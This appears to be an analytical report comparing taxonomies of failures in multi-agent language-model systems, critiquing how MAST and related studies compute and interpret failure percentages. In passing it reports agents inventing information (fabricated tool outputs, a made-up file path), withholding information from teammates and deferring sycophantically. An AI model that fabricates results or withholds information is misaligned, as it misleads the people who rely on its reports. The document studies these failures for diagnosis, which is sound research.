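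Cemri and colleagues test how distinct the modes are by calculating how strongly they correlate. A correlation of 0 means that one fault doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always occur together. The correlations between the three categories range from 0.17 to 0.32, while those between some individual modes reach 0.63.

The low correlations between categories are mildly reassuring. Squaring a correlation of 0.32 shows that a straight-line relation between two categories accounts for about 10% of the variation in either one. We would expect much more if they were different names for the same thing. But a lot of random error in the labels would also pull the correlations towards zero. Some positive correlation is inevitable, because a long and difficult run gives agents more chances to commit every kind of fault.

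A correlation of 0.63 means the two modes share about 40% of their variation, which is a lot for modes that are supposed to be separate. One fault may be causing the other, as when an agent loses its history and then repeats steps it no longer remembers. A third problem may be causing both, or annotators may be giving one event two names. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters when repairing a system. A single repair might remove both faults in the first two cases, but if annotators gave one event two names, there was only one fault to repair.

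### How the names and shares changed

The list went through several published versions in 2025, and people still cite the older ones. The earliest, in the workshop paper *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan, Cemri and colleagues, 2025), had eighteen modes in four categories, including "organizational breakdowns", which is not a category in later versions. The March 2025 version of the main paper had fourteen modes in three categories and called the list MASFT. Later versions call the list MAST and its first category "system design issues".

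| Version | First category | Its share | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Specification and system design failures | 37.17% | 31.41% | 31.41% |
| April 2025 | Specification issues | 41.77% | 36.94% | 21.30% |
| October 2025 | System design issues | 44.2% | 32.35% | 23.5% |

The verification share fell by ten percentage points between March and April. The March figures come from 151 traces of five frameworks, and the later versions add frameworks and traces. That alone could explain the change, since a framework with a weak reviewer will add verification faults and one that tends to loop will add repeated steps. The shares describe the traces the researchers had at the time, and there's no reason to expect them to hold for other systems.

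Which version a source cites therefore matters. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) appeared more than half a year after the October version but still gives the April shares. NeurIPS, where Cemri and colleagues published the paper, lists it once with the category name "specification issues" and once with "system design issues". A reader comparing two papers that cite MAST could easily conclude that misalignment had fallen from 37% to 32% because agents were improving, when the papers had only used different versions.

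The change of name from "specification issues" to "system design issues" changes the implied cause of the failures. A user or developer writes the specification, so the old name suggests that the instructions were bad, while the new one suggests that the framework was. The annotators' marks don't favor either reading. An annotator who marks step repetition has seen an agent do the same thing twice, but may not know why.

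### Is it the organisation or the model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that these failures come more from how the agents are organised than from the underlying models. They compare agent teams to human institutions, where capable people can fail catastrophically if their organisation has a flawed structure, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 work on accidents. Research on "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, found that well-defined design principles can prevent such failures. If agent teams are similar, putting a better model into a badly organised team will leave many of its problems unsolved.

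Some direct evidence supports this view. The Wordle program kept its fixed list after the user's request became clearer. Changing ChatDev's roles and workflow also improved its results with the same model, which suggests that the results don't depend on the model alone.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures among agents with private information, offers indirect support. It argues that step repetition, loss of history and conversation resets require a process that the agents share, and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes make up 20.7% of MAST's marks. If a change in architecture removed them, they would be faults of architecture in a fairly strong sense, because the same model would stop committing them once the developers arranged its memory differently. The argument seems too strong for step repetition, though, because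 an agent with its own context can still repeat a step.

One objection is that many of the modes also describe a weak model that doesn't follow instructions. An agent that breaks a requirement of the task (1.1), leaves its role (1.2) or fails to stop when it should (1.5) may have received good instructions. These three modes make up 25.7% of the marks. Adding mode 2.6, where an agent doesn't follow its own reasoning, brings the figure to 38.9%. Cemri and colleagues concede that a model's limited ability to follow instructions can cause some of these faults. They also say that misalignment between agents calls for better "social reasoning", which sounds much more like a property of the model than of the way the system is organised.

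The comparison with human organisations is weaker than it looks for the same reason. It applies to sophisticated people who fail because of the structure around them. Organisational theorists don't usually have in mind an employee who can't remember whether they have already done a step, or who decides to edit one file and then edits another. Before blaming the structure, one would want to know that the agents could do their own jobs.

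Better prompts and a new arrangement of agents raised ChatDev's success rate by 14% but left many failures. In the March version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign of "fundamental design flaws" that need structural redesign. But we would also expect failures to remain after a change in design if the model were too weak for the task, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

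A proper test would vary the model and the framework separately. If faults depend mostly on the framework, the organisational view is right, and if they depend mostly on the model, the objection is right. The later post about ITBench suggests that the model matters a lot, since traces from GPT-OSS-120B had about twice as many failure modes there as traces from Gemini-3-Flash. It doesn't show that a still better model would eliminate them.

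The question may also be somewhat less deep than the debate suggests, because design and model ability can substitute for each other. In the AppWorld run, a developer could have prevented the failure by putting the username format in the supervisor's instructions, or a better model could have prevented it by asking for the format. Calling the failure "organisational" is then mostly a statement about which repair is easier, and in early 2025 rewriting a prompt was usually easier than waiting for a new model.

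It seems right that the same model can do better in a better-designed team. The stronger claim, that better models won't be enough, is much less secure, and the March paper introduces it with the words "we conjecture". *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents the same idea as something that the study "finds", and uses it to argue for redundancy instead of more capable agents. With redundancy, several agents do the same work and the system uses their consensus.

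Redundancy is a strange lesson to draw from MAST. It works best when errors are independent, so that the agents who get a step right can outvote the one who gets it wrong. A flaw in how the system is organised affects every copy in the same way. If ChatDev's workflow produces a program with a fixed word list when the user asked for one without it, five copies of ChatDev will probably all make the same mistake.

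## What the published percentages measure

MAST's fourteen percentages add up to 100%, apart from rounding. In the caption to their taxonomy diagram, Cemri and colleagues call these percentages the "prevalence" of each failure mode in 1,642 traces. In medicine, prevalence means the fraction of people who have a condition. Prevalences in that sense need not add up to 100%, because one trace can have several faults, just as one patient can have several conditions.

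The total suggests that the figures are label shares, meaning the number of marks for one mode divided by the number of marks for all modes. Most readers probably want the trace rate, which is the fraction of traces in which the annotator marked the mode at all. Since each mode gets a single yes or no per trace, the two are easy to relate. If $r_i$ is the trace rate of mode $i$ and $L$ is the average number of marks per trace, the label share is

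$$s_i = \frac{r_i}{L}, \qquad L = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{14}$$

To turn a share into a rate, we multiply it by $L$. We can't calculate $L$ from the shares alone, but another table in the paper gives a lower bound. In 400 runs on open models, the annotator marked mode 2.5 (ignoring a teammate's input) 96 times. That mode makes up 1.9% of all marks, so there must be at least about 5,000 marks in total, or three per trace. Incorrect verification (3.3), with 9.1% of the marks, would then occur in at least 28% of traces. This inference assumes that the shares and the table count the same marks.

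Only 8.2 of the 23.5 percentage points under "verification" are for missing or incomplete checks, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of runs failed because nobody checked the result.

We also can't calculate the fraction of traces with at least one verification fault. At three marks per trace, it would be about 28% if the three modes overlapped as much as possible and about 72% if they never overlapped.

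### One model in two frameworks

The table of open models gives counts instead of shares, so both measures can be calculated from it. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks, once with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and once with CodeLlama, an older 7-billion-parameter one. Each cell below gives the number of traces out of 100 with the fault, followed by the fault's share of the marks in that column.

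| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition (1.3) | 96 (32.8%) | 35 (16.4%) | 97 (12.1%) | 99 (17.1%) |
| Unaware of termination conditions (1.5) | 94 (32.1%) | 3 (1.4%) | 97 (12.1%) | 76 (13.1%) |
| No or incomplete verification (3.2) | 16 (5.5%) | 51 (23.9%) | 67 (8.4%) | 55 (9.5%) |
| Incorrect verification (3.3) | 12 (4.1%) | 32 (15.0%) | 69 (8.6%) | 56 (9.7%) |
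| All marks, fourteen modes | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

With Qwen, missing and incorrect checks (3.2 and 3.3) account for 28 of ChatDev's 293 marks, or 9.6%. In MetaGPT, with the same model and tasks, they account for 83 of 213, or 39%. Whether verification looks like a minor problem or the first thing to repair therefore depends on which framework is studied.

ChatDev's marks are mainly for agents repeating themselves and not knowing when to stop. Step repetition makes up a third of the marks but occurs in 96 of the 100 traces. ChatDev's design may explain part of this. Its agents work in pairs and talk until one signals that the job is done, so a model that is bad at recognising the end can keep a conversation going for a long time. The model matters too, since on an earlier set of 30 tasks with GPT-4o, the annotator marked step repetition in only 20% of ChatDev's runs.

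A share can also move in the opposite direction from the rate, which can mislead a developer who tracks only shares. When CodeLlama replaces Qwen in MetaGPT, incorrect verification rises from 32 traces to 56, but its share falls from 15.0% to 9.7% because other mistakes increase even more.

Fixing one type of failure raises the other types' shares of the total. If someone removed every case of step repetition from ChatDev's runs on Qwen and changed nothing else, the share of missing and incorrect checks would rise from 9.6% to 14.2%, even though their number stayed the same.

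These four columns vary both the framework and the model, so they also come fairly close to the test that would help settle whether the organisation or the model causes the failures. Going from Qwen to CodeLlama multiplies the number of marks by about 2.7 in either framework, while going from MetaGPT to ChatDev multiplies it by about 1.4 with either model, so the model has the larger effect on the number of faults. The framework has a large effect on which faults occur with Qwen, but a much smaller one with CodeLlama, where missing and incorrect checks make up 17% of the marks in ChatDev and 19% in MetaGPT.

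The 2.7 comes from comparing a decent coding model with a small, weak one, so it would be a mistake to generalise it. Among stronger models, the framework seems to matter at least as much as the model. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design faults than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer faults in system design and misalignment than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many in verification. The direction is the same with Qwen, and Cemri and colleagues attribute it to ChatDev's separate phases for testing and review.

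### Which runs went into the pool

Since profiles differ this much, the overall percentages depend on how many traces came from each system. Of the 1,642 traces, 597 came from AG2, 430 from MetaGPT and 330 from ChatDev, together 83% of the total. HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied 30 each. AppWorld's agents often stop too early and OpenManus tends to repeat steps, but these faults barely affect the overall percentages. If each framework had supplied the same number of traces, the same annotator would have produced a different list of the most common faults.

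Traces with many faults also count for more than traces with few. The 200 CodeLlama runs are 12% of the dataset, but they have 1,381 marks, which could be as much as 27% of all marks if the total is near its minimum of about 5,000. CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, may therefore have influenced the percentages over twice as much as its share of runs would suggest.

Other copies of the data contain different mixes of traces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 1,242 labelled traces from nine framework-model pairings, all using GPT-4o or Claude. That is 400 fewer than 1,642, which matches the number of runs on Qwen and CodeLlama, so those are presumably the missing ones. Anyone who recalculates the shares from that version shouldn't expect to get the published figures.

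Task difficulty also matters. Cemri and colleagues report results for AG2 on three benchmarks: GSM (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and OlympiadBench. The first three columns of figures show marks per trace, which can exceed 1 because each category contains several failure modes.

| Benchmark | System design | Misalignment | Verification | Verification's share of marks |
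|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 17% |
| MMLU | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 22% |
| OlympiadBench | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 22% |

Verification faults per trace go up by about 80% from school maths to olympiad problems, while their share rises by only five percentage points. Even that small rise is doubtful, because the accompanying text describes GSM as having far fewer misalignment faults than the other benchmarks, but the table gives it the most. If the table's 1.33 is a misprint for 0.33, which would fit the text, verification's share is 30% on GSM and falls as the problems get harder, although the number of verification faults per trace still rises.

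The three benchmarks may also have been run with different models. The table lists GPT-4o for all three, but the paper's inventory of the dataset lists GPT-4o only for OlympiadBench, with GPT-4o-mini for MMLU and GPT-4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the GSM problems. Harder problems plausibly produce more faults, but some of the difference here may come from the models.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, tested whether the failure profile depends on how the agents communicate. In 851 MAST traces from ChatDev, Magentic-One and MetaGPT, they compared the count of each failure mode with the count expected if every communication pattern produced the fourteen modes in the same proportions. The differences were far too large to be chance ($\chi^2 = 409.9$, $p \approx 10^{-70}$).

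This is strong evidence that the three groups fail differently, but it doesn't show that the communication pattern is why. Each framework has only one pattern in these traces, so a difference between patterns is also a difference between frameworks. The tasks differ too, since Magentic-One answered general assistant questions while the other two wrote programs. It also isn't obvious which pattern a framework has. Liu and colleagues classify MetaGPT as a shared message pool, in which agents post to a common board, while Cemri and colleagues call it an assembly line.

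Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict MAST's labels from simple features of a trace, such as its length and certain keywords. Its macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each of the fourteen modes and then averages the results, was 0.49 on traces from frameworks in the training data and 0.23 on traces from a framework outside the training data. On that new framework, its predictions clustered on the two modes that were most common in the other two frameworks. Someone who expects a new system to fail in the proportions MAST reports is making much the same mistake.

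Systems outside MAST also have characteristic faults. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, sorted the failed cases of three open-source systems by hand and assigned each case one type of failure. In AutoGen-Code, 48% of failures were incorrect code, and another third were bad decompositions of the task. RCLAgent had neither kind of failure. It missed a critical trace in 53% of its failed cases and made a faulty query for metrics in 42%. In SWE-Agent, 46% of failures were incorrect code, and the rest were errors in finding the right place in a program or in editing it.

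The percentages are consistent with samples of 29, 19 and 39 cases, so the exact values don't mean much. Part of the contrast also comes from how the failure types are named, because a system that never queries metrics can't make a "metrics query error". One advantage of these percentages is that they are fractions of failed cases, since Zhang and colleagues gave each case exactly one type.

### Are some faults fatal?

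Cemri and colleagues compared the failure modes an LLM annotator marked in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling it which runs had succeeded. They conclude that some modes are more "fatal" than others. They found not knowing when to stop (1.5) and withholding information (2.4) "almost exclusively in failed runs", while missing and incorrect checks were also frequent in successful ones.

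The paper reports these results as percentages, from which the sample sizes can be inferred. ChatDev's figures are all multiples of 10% for successful runs and 5% for failed runs, which fits 10 successes and 20 failures. MetaGPT's figures fit 12 successes and 18 failures. The inference is fairly safe because these counts give 30 runs per framework and reproduce the failure rates of 66.7% and 60% that the paper reports elsewhere.

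On these numbers, withholding information occurred in one failed run of each framework, and not knowing when to stop occurred in two failed runs of each. Most of the 60 runs failed, so even if these faults were unrelated to the outcome, both cases of withholding information would fall in failed runs about 40% of the time, and all four cases of not knowing when to stop would do so about 15% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with these faults always causing failure, and also with their having nothing to do with the outcome.

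The verification modes are just as hard to read:

| | Successful runs (22) | Failed runs (38) |
|---|---|---|
| No or incomplete verification (3.2) | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) |
| Incorrect verification (3.3) | 4 (18%) | 10 (26%) |
| Unaware of termination conditions (1.5) | 0 | 4 (11%) |
| Information withholding (2.4) | 0 | 2 (5%) |
| All marks per run | 1.05 | 1.34 |

Six runs are too few to show that skipping a check slightly helped the team, as the figures taken literally would suggest. The evidence that other failure modes are fatal is about as weak. Even the difference in total marks per run, 1.05 against 1.34, could easily be chance in a sample this small.

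The successful runs had about one marked fault each, so a fault isn't enough to make a run fail.

A larger sample would help, but whether an annotator marks a fault can also depend on how the run turned out, even if nobody tells the annotator the result. Suppose an agent diagnoses an outage, glances at one graph and closes the case. If the diagnosis is visibly wrong, the annotator will probably mark incorrect verification. If it's right, the annotator may accept the same glance as an adequate check. Incorrect verification would then predict failure very well, partly because the failure made the verification look incorrect.

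### MAST labels on newer models

The largest published attempt to compare failure profiles across newer models is the ITBench study that Cemri and colleagues first posted in December 2025. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces in which an agent looked for the cause of an outage. Recall here is the share of true causes that the agent found.

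| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch (2.6) | 31% | 92% of failed traces | 94% |
| Loss of conversation history (1.4) | none | 7% | 24% |

These percentages are trace rates, and converting them to label shares can obscure large differences. An agent on GPT-OSS-120B acted against its own reasoning in 94% of traces, three times as often as one on Gemini-3-Flash. Dividing each rate by the number of modes per failed trace gives label shares of roughly 18% for GPT-OSS-120B and 12% for Gemini-3-Flash. Both are close to this mode's 13.2% share in MAST, so someone comparing only shares could report that the failure profile had hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

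But the traces come from an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used tools and apparently had no teammates. Sebin and colleagues accordingly describe the misalignment category as covering how agents talk to each other "or the environment". We can learn something from their results about how newer models fail on long tasks, but very little about whether newer models are better teammates, since an agent working alone has no teammate to ignore or mislead.

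Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, and report that it is 52% more frequent in failed Gemini-3-Flash runs than in successful ones. Later, they list it among the faults from which a system can recover. They also describe reasoning-action mismatch as both a predictor of failure and recoverable.

Both descriptions can be true if a fault is common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones, but then "fatal" is the wrong word for it. The comparisons also rest on fewer runs than one might expect from the total of 310. If each GPT-OSS-120B run either found the cause or didn't, a recall of 12.4% means that 13 runs found it.

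Step repetition, the mode with the largest share in MAST, occurs in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Sebin and colleagues explain that repairing a service often requires querying the same metric several times to see whether the service is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less in failed runs than in successful ones, perhaps because it stopped too soon. MAST's definition covers only unnecessary repetition, so many of these labels may be wrong. If they are right, they show that a fault can be present in nearly every trace without doing visible harm. Either way, a developer who started with the most common mode would be working on the wrong problem.

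The results in the table also depend on the agent design, not only on the three models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) tested the same models on 35 ITBench scenarios, with three runs of each, using a Codex-based agent and a design in which ordinary code controls the investigation and the model judges one component at a time. On a score that required a majority of the three runs, GPT-OSS-120B's recall rose from 5.7% with the Codex-based agent to 88.6% with the code-controlled design, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 74.3% to 94.3%.

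The gap between the models shrank from 69 points to 6. The new design also gives the model its evidence in prepared packets, so we can't attribute the smaller gap to the change in control alone. But the result weakens the case that the differences in the number of failure modes on ITBench come from the models. GPT-OSS-120B's forgetfulness could well come from giving it a long investigation without helping it keep track.

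*Ask Your Advisor* studies newer models in an actual team. It runs Magentic-One with Gemini 3 Flash, which can get advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It avoids some of the trouble with MAST's percentages by assigning each failed run one primary failure mode, as well as listing every mode that occurs. The shares of primary modes therefore add up to 100% of failed runs. If verification faults were the primary mode in 23.5% of failed runs, that would be much closer to what people usually take MAST's figure to mean, provided the annotator can tell which fault was the main one.

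Even then, the failure profile depends on which tasks the failures come from. With Gemini 3 Flash alone, the team failed 82% of its 50 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 27.5% of its 40 customer service tasks from τ²-bench. One pass through both sets produces 41 failures in software repair and 11 in customer service, so a combined profile would mostly describe software repair. With Gemini 3.1 Pro doing the work, the failure rates fall to 38% and 1.7%, which leaves about 19 failures in software repair and, in most passes, one or none in customer service.

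## Taxonomies built from other traces

Cemri and colleagues built MAST mostly from traces of teams that write programs or solve maths problems. Other researchers have used traces of debates, web searches, customer service and repairs to cloud services, and have arrived at different categories and percentages. Several of the newer taxonomies have a label for invented information, which MAST lacks, but labels for an agent that accepts such information are much rarer.

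The taxonomies also differ in how they classify failures. A survey by Qi and colleagues groups them into those that follow the structure of the system, the stages of a run, and the causal course of a failure. The same fabricated test report could therefore be classified under the tester, under the testing stage, or as the first event that made the failure inevitable.

### Agents that debate

One of the larger new collections consists mainly of debates. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks from eight question sets on medicine, finance, ethics, programming, general knowledge and puzzles that require combining several facts. The agents used seven open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and usually worked in teams of three, five or seven.

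In a standard debate, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In later rounds it read the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and kept or changed its answer. The debate ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator picked an answer. Some teams also had a supervisor who asked questions, or roles such as sceptic and verifier. The programming teams wrote and reviewed code over several rounds.

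Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and Pitre and colleagues kept the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round. The other 332 ended after one round, presumably because the agents all gave the same wrong answer. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of communication, since the agents had not yet read each other's messages, but the percentages therefore don't measure how often a team fails without communication contributing to the failure.

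People read traces to build MAST. Here, language models did most of the reading, and they started from six headings that the researchers had chosen in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each failed run and gave it three to eight short tags, each with evidence from the trace.
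2. It sorted the tags under the six headings and proposed five or six labels for each heading from a sample of 50 tags. The researchers then removed redundant labels.
3. Software grouped the leftover tags by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether each group deserved a new label.
4. Labels with more than 600 distinct tags went through the same procedure again, which split them into finer ones.

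This produced 26 labels, three of which divide into a total of 11 finer ones. (The paper's main text gives 24 and 11. The numbers here come from its full list of definitions.)

The last step makes the list very detailed where failures are common and coarse elsewhere. For example, "premature consensus" is divided into four subtypes, one of which covers agents that agree because others agree. That subtype occurs in 1,053 of the failed runs. "Sycophancy", listed under a different heading, covers agents that defer to another agent or to the majority without judging the claim for themselves, and it occurs in only one failed run. The two definitions overlap so much that the difference in counts reflects how the failures were sorted more than how the agents behaved. A reader who looked up only "sycophancy" would conclude that agents almost never defer in this way.

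Other labels exist because of how the experimenters set up the debates. An agent without an answer could have its response recorded as UNKNOWN, so the list includes a label for teams that fail to recover from an UNKNOWN. This label applies to 23% of the failed runs. More than a third of the UNKNOWN responses were blank. MAST has no corresponding label, and a team without that answer format would never receive this one.

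### Checking the labels

Three annotators each read 200 randomly chosen failed runs and first described in their own words what had gone wrong, without seeing the list. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched one of the finer labels and 98.1% matched one of the six headings. This is a good test because language models wrote the list, which could easily have reflected what models tend to write about failure instead of what people see in the traces. However, the researchers did the matching themselves, and headings as broad as "reasoning" will fit most errors.

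The annotators then labelled the runs again using the list, choosing as many labels as applied. Pitre and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one annotator marks recovery and consensus, and the other marks those two and reasoning, the overlap is 2/3. The measured overlap was 0.82 on the headings and 0.73 on the finer labels.

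The automatic labels matched the final human ones with a micro-F1 of 0.91 on the headings and 0.84 on the finer labels. Micro-F1 combines precision and recall after pooling all the labels, so common labels count more. Like Jaccard overlap, and unlike kappa, it doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Guessing can score well here because some headings apply to almost every run. If the human labels occur about as often as the automatic ones, giving every run the five most common headings, without reading any traces, would score about 0.77. On the 26 labels, the same kind of guessing would score at most about 0.47, so the 0.84 is the more impressive result even though it looks weaker.

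The summaries seem to have been important, because when Pitre and colleagues asked ordinary language models to label whole debates directly, the results were uneven and especially poor on the finer labels.

### Which failures dominate the debates

The six headings occur at very different rates. The second column of figures counts every mark, as MAST's percentages do.

| Heading | Failed runs with at least one mark | Share of all marks |
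|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | 27.5% |
| Coordination | 53.0% | 12.3% |
| Tool or evidence use | 44.5% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication | 14.2% | 3.2% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often failing to correct a mistake, rather than making it. The presence of a recovery failure in 94.9% of failed runs is weaker support for this than it seems. A standard debate goes past the first round only if the agents disagree. If it then ends with a wrong answer, they have failed to settle the disagreement correctly. That is nearly the definition of a recovery failure, so the 5% of failed runs without one are perhaps more surprising.

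It also isn't clear how many of these mistakes the agents could have corrected. MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, supplied 755 of the failed runs, more than any other set. In some of these debates the agents had no sources to consult, and they got only 12% to 18% of the questions right. They had instructions not to invent unsupported details, but also to choose the best short answer even if they were unsure. "Unsupported assumption or guessing" occurs in 24% of all failed runs, and the agents did some of that guessing because they were instructed to answer.

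The frequency of the finer labels varies with the task, much as the frequency of MAST's modes varies with the framework. Errors in calculating or representing numbers occurred in 25.9% of the failed runs on financial questions and 2.7% of the other failed runs. Agents missed an edge case, such as an empty list, in 27.9% of the failed runs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 3.0% of the other failed runs. A different mix of questions might also have changed which labels had enough examples to be split.

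### Errors in debates that succeeded

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 multi-round debates that ended with the right answer. GPT-5.4-nano listed the errors in each debate without being given the outcome, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with failed debates on the same six sets of questions, which exclude programming.

| | Correct debates | Failed debates |
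|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any recovery fault | 37% | 94% |
| Any consensus fault | 51% | 93% |
| Any coordination fault | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning fault | 35% | 35% |
| Any tool or evidence fault | 39% | 38% |
| Any communication fault | 35% | 18% |

Taken literally, this means that agents make mistakes in reasoning and evidence equally often whether the team succeeds or fails, and that the difference lies in what the team does about them. That would be an important result, and it's plausible, but there are several reasons for caution.

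Part of the contrast follows from the definitions. "Persistent wrong framing" means agents keep using a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a correction. A team that does this will usually get the answer wrong, so the label should be rare among successful debates.

A bigger problem is that the two columns come from different prompts. For the failed runs, Pitre and colleagues told the model that the team had failed and asked it to explain why. For the correct ones, they asked it to list only the errors it could support with a quotation. Communication faults, for example, are about twice as common in the debates that succeeded. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to the second prompt picking up minor issues that the first missed, such as reasoning that nobody challenged properly. They therefore interpret only the large gaps between the columns.

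Even a large gap may not be reliable. In another experiment in the same paper, Pitre and colleagues paired 152 failed debates with 152 correct ones on the same questions, and had a newer model label them all without knowing the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates (44%), which is close to the average of the 20% and 71% in the table. But according to the appendix, those 134 cases were split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates.

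The paired set also differs in that it includes programming tasks, favours longer debates and uses a stricter definition of premature consensus. Two labelling runs agreed on only 81% of the debates (kappa 0.62). Labelling errors would make a real difference look smaller, but they would not normally hide a gap of 51 percentage points. The paired comparison is probably the better guide, because it keeps the question and the annotator's instructions the same. If so, agreeing too early may be a habit of these teams that does about as much harm as good, since the early majority is often right.

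### Marking every error

Pitre and colleagues label what a group does with its members' answers. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to that of a software engineer reading a log. Its 20 categories, defined largely from earlier research, fall into three groups: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last group includes expired passwords, overloaded servers and missing files, none of which MAST covers.

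Four annotators with debugging experience applied the categories to 148 traces, checking each model call and tool call. They marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. About four in five traces come from a system in which a manager delegates to a search agent, both running on OpenAI's o3-mini, to answer questions from GAIA. The rest come from a single agent that repairs software, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they involve no teammates.

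Two categories, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions, make up 42% of the errors. Deshpande and colleagues deliberately gave the software agent extra rules in order to produce errors, so this figure does not describe agents in general. For example, the agent was not allowed to print more than 500 characters at a time, and one of the marked errors is a breach of that rule. Many of these errors also did little damage, since annotators gave a low impact rating to about 44% of the errors in how agents produce output.

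*TRAIL* has two categories for invented information. A "language-only" hallucination is a statement without grounds, such as the software agent's remark, made without looking, that a variable didn't seem to contain file paths. In a "tool-related" hallucination, the agent invents a tool's output or claims the tool has an ability it lacks. The written definition of the first category refers to conflict with real-world knowledge, but the annotators did not look anything up outside the trace, so in practice they were marking something close to what this report calls an unsupported claim.

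Language-only hallucinations were also among the harder errors to mark. When other researchers reviewed 63 of the traces, they changed the annotations of only 5% to 6% of the steps, but these hallucinations accounted for over a fifth of the changes. Deshpande and colleagues interpret the low rate of changes as high agreement. This measure tends to overstate agreement, because a reviewer who sees an existing label is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently.

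### Marking only the decisive error

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, also had annotators mark every failure, but then asked them to choose the "critical failure", the first from which the run doesn't recover. In one run by Magentic-One, the web agent failed to get a research paper. The orchestrator switched to an agent that reads files, which then tried to open a file at a path that didn't exist. The made-up path is the critical failure, because the team had recovered from the web agent's failure.

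Each of the collection's 170 failed runs gets exactly one of nine categories for its critical failure. On 30 traces, three annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.89. The table gives the percentage of runs in each group that had each of the main kinds of critical failure. τ-bench tests customer service for a shop, and Flash is a Microsoft system that diagnoses faults in cloud services.

| Critical failure | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Traces from MAST and Who&When (45) |
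|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's or agent's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Broke instructions or the plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invented information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Lacked information about the request | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked by a safety rule or website | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |

The τ-bench runs have a single agent that talks to a simulated customer. The other 131 runs come from multi-agent systems. The customer service agent most often failed because it lacked some detail of the request, which makes sense because much of its job is finding out what the customer wants. Magentic-One, which browses the open web, often ran into websites that blocked it.

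"Invention of New Information" was the critical failure in 17 of the 170 failed runs (10%), including 16 of the 131 failed multi-agent runs (12%). These counts are converted from percentages of failed runs, not of marks. The category also covers agents that alter information or leave out something relevant, and such an omission would count as withholding in MAST if a teammate needed the information. Some of the 16 runs may therefore not involve an invented claim.

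### Where in the system a failure starts

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* that lists like MAST describe symptoms, such as step repetition, not causes. They studied systems built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users connect ready-made parts, called nodes, with little programming. A node might call a language model, search a collection of documents, run code or decide which node comes next.

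They collected 307 failed runs from ten such workflows, including travel planners, research assistants and coding tools. For each failure, three annotators looked for the earliest node at which a corrected action would have made the run succeed. They discussed uncertain cases and reviewed each other's labels until they agreed, so we don't know how much they differed at first.

Nodes that call a language model or an agent caused over half of the failures. Nodes that control the order of work came second, and nodes that retrieve knowledge came third. In 32% of the failures, the problem started in one node and became visible in another. In one example, a travel plan didn't fit the available time because a planning agent seven steps earlier had ignored travel time. The agent made this mistake because its prompt didn't explain how to divide up the task.

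Ma and colleagues call these workflows multi-agent systems, which is fair insofar as several language models work under separate instructions. But in a simple chain, a node only passes its output forward. The node that writes up the travel plan can't check with the planner whether the plan includes travel time, so it is somewhat unfair to call the node credulous for using the plan.

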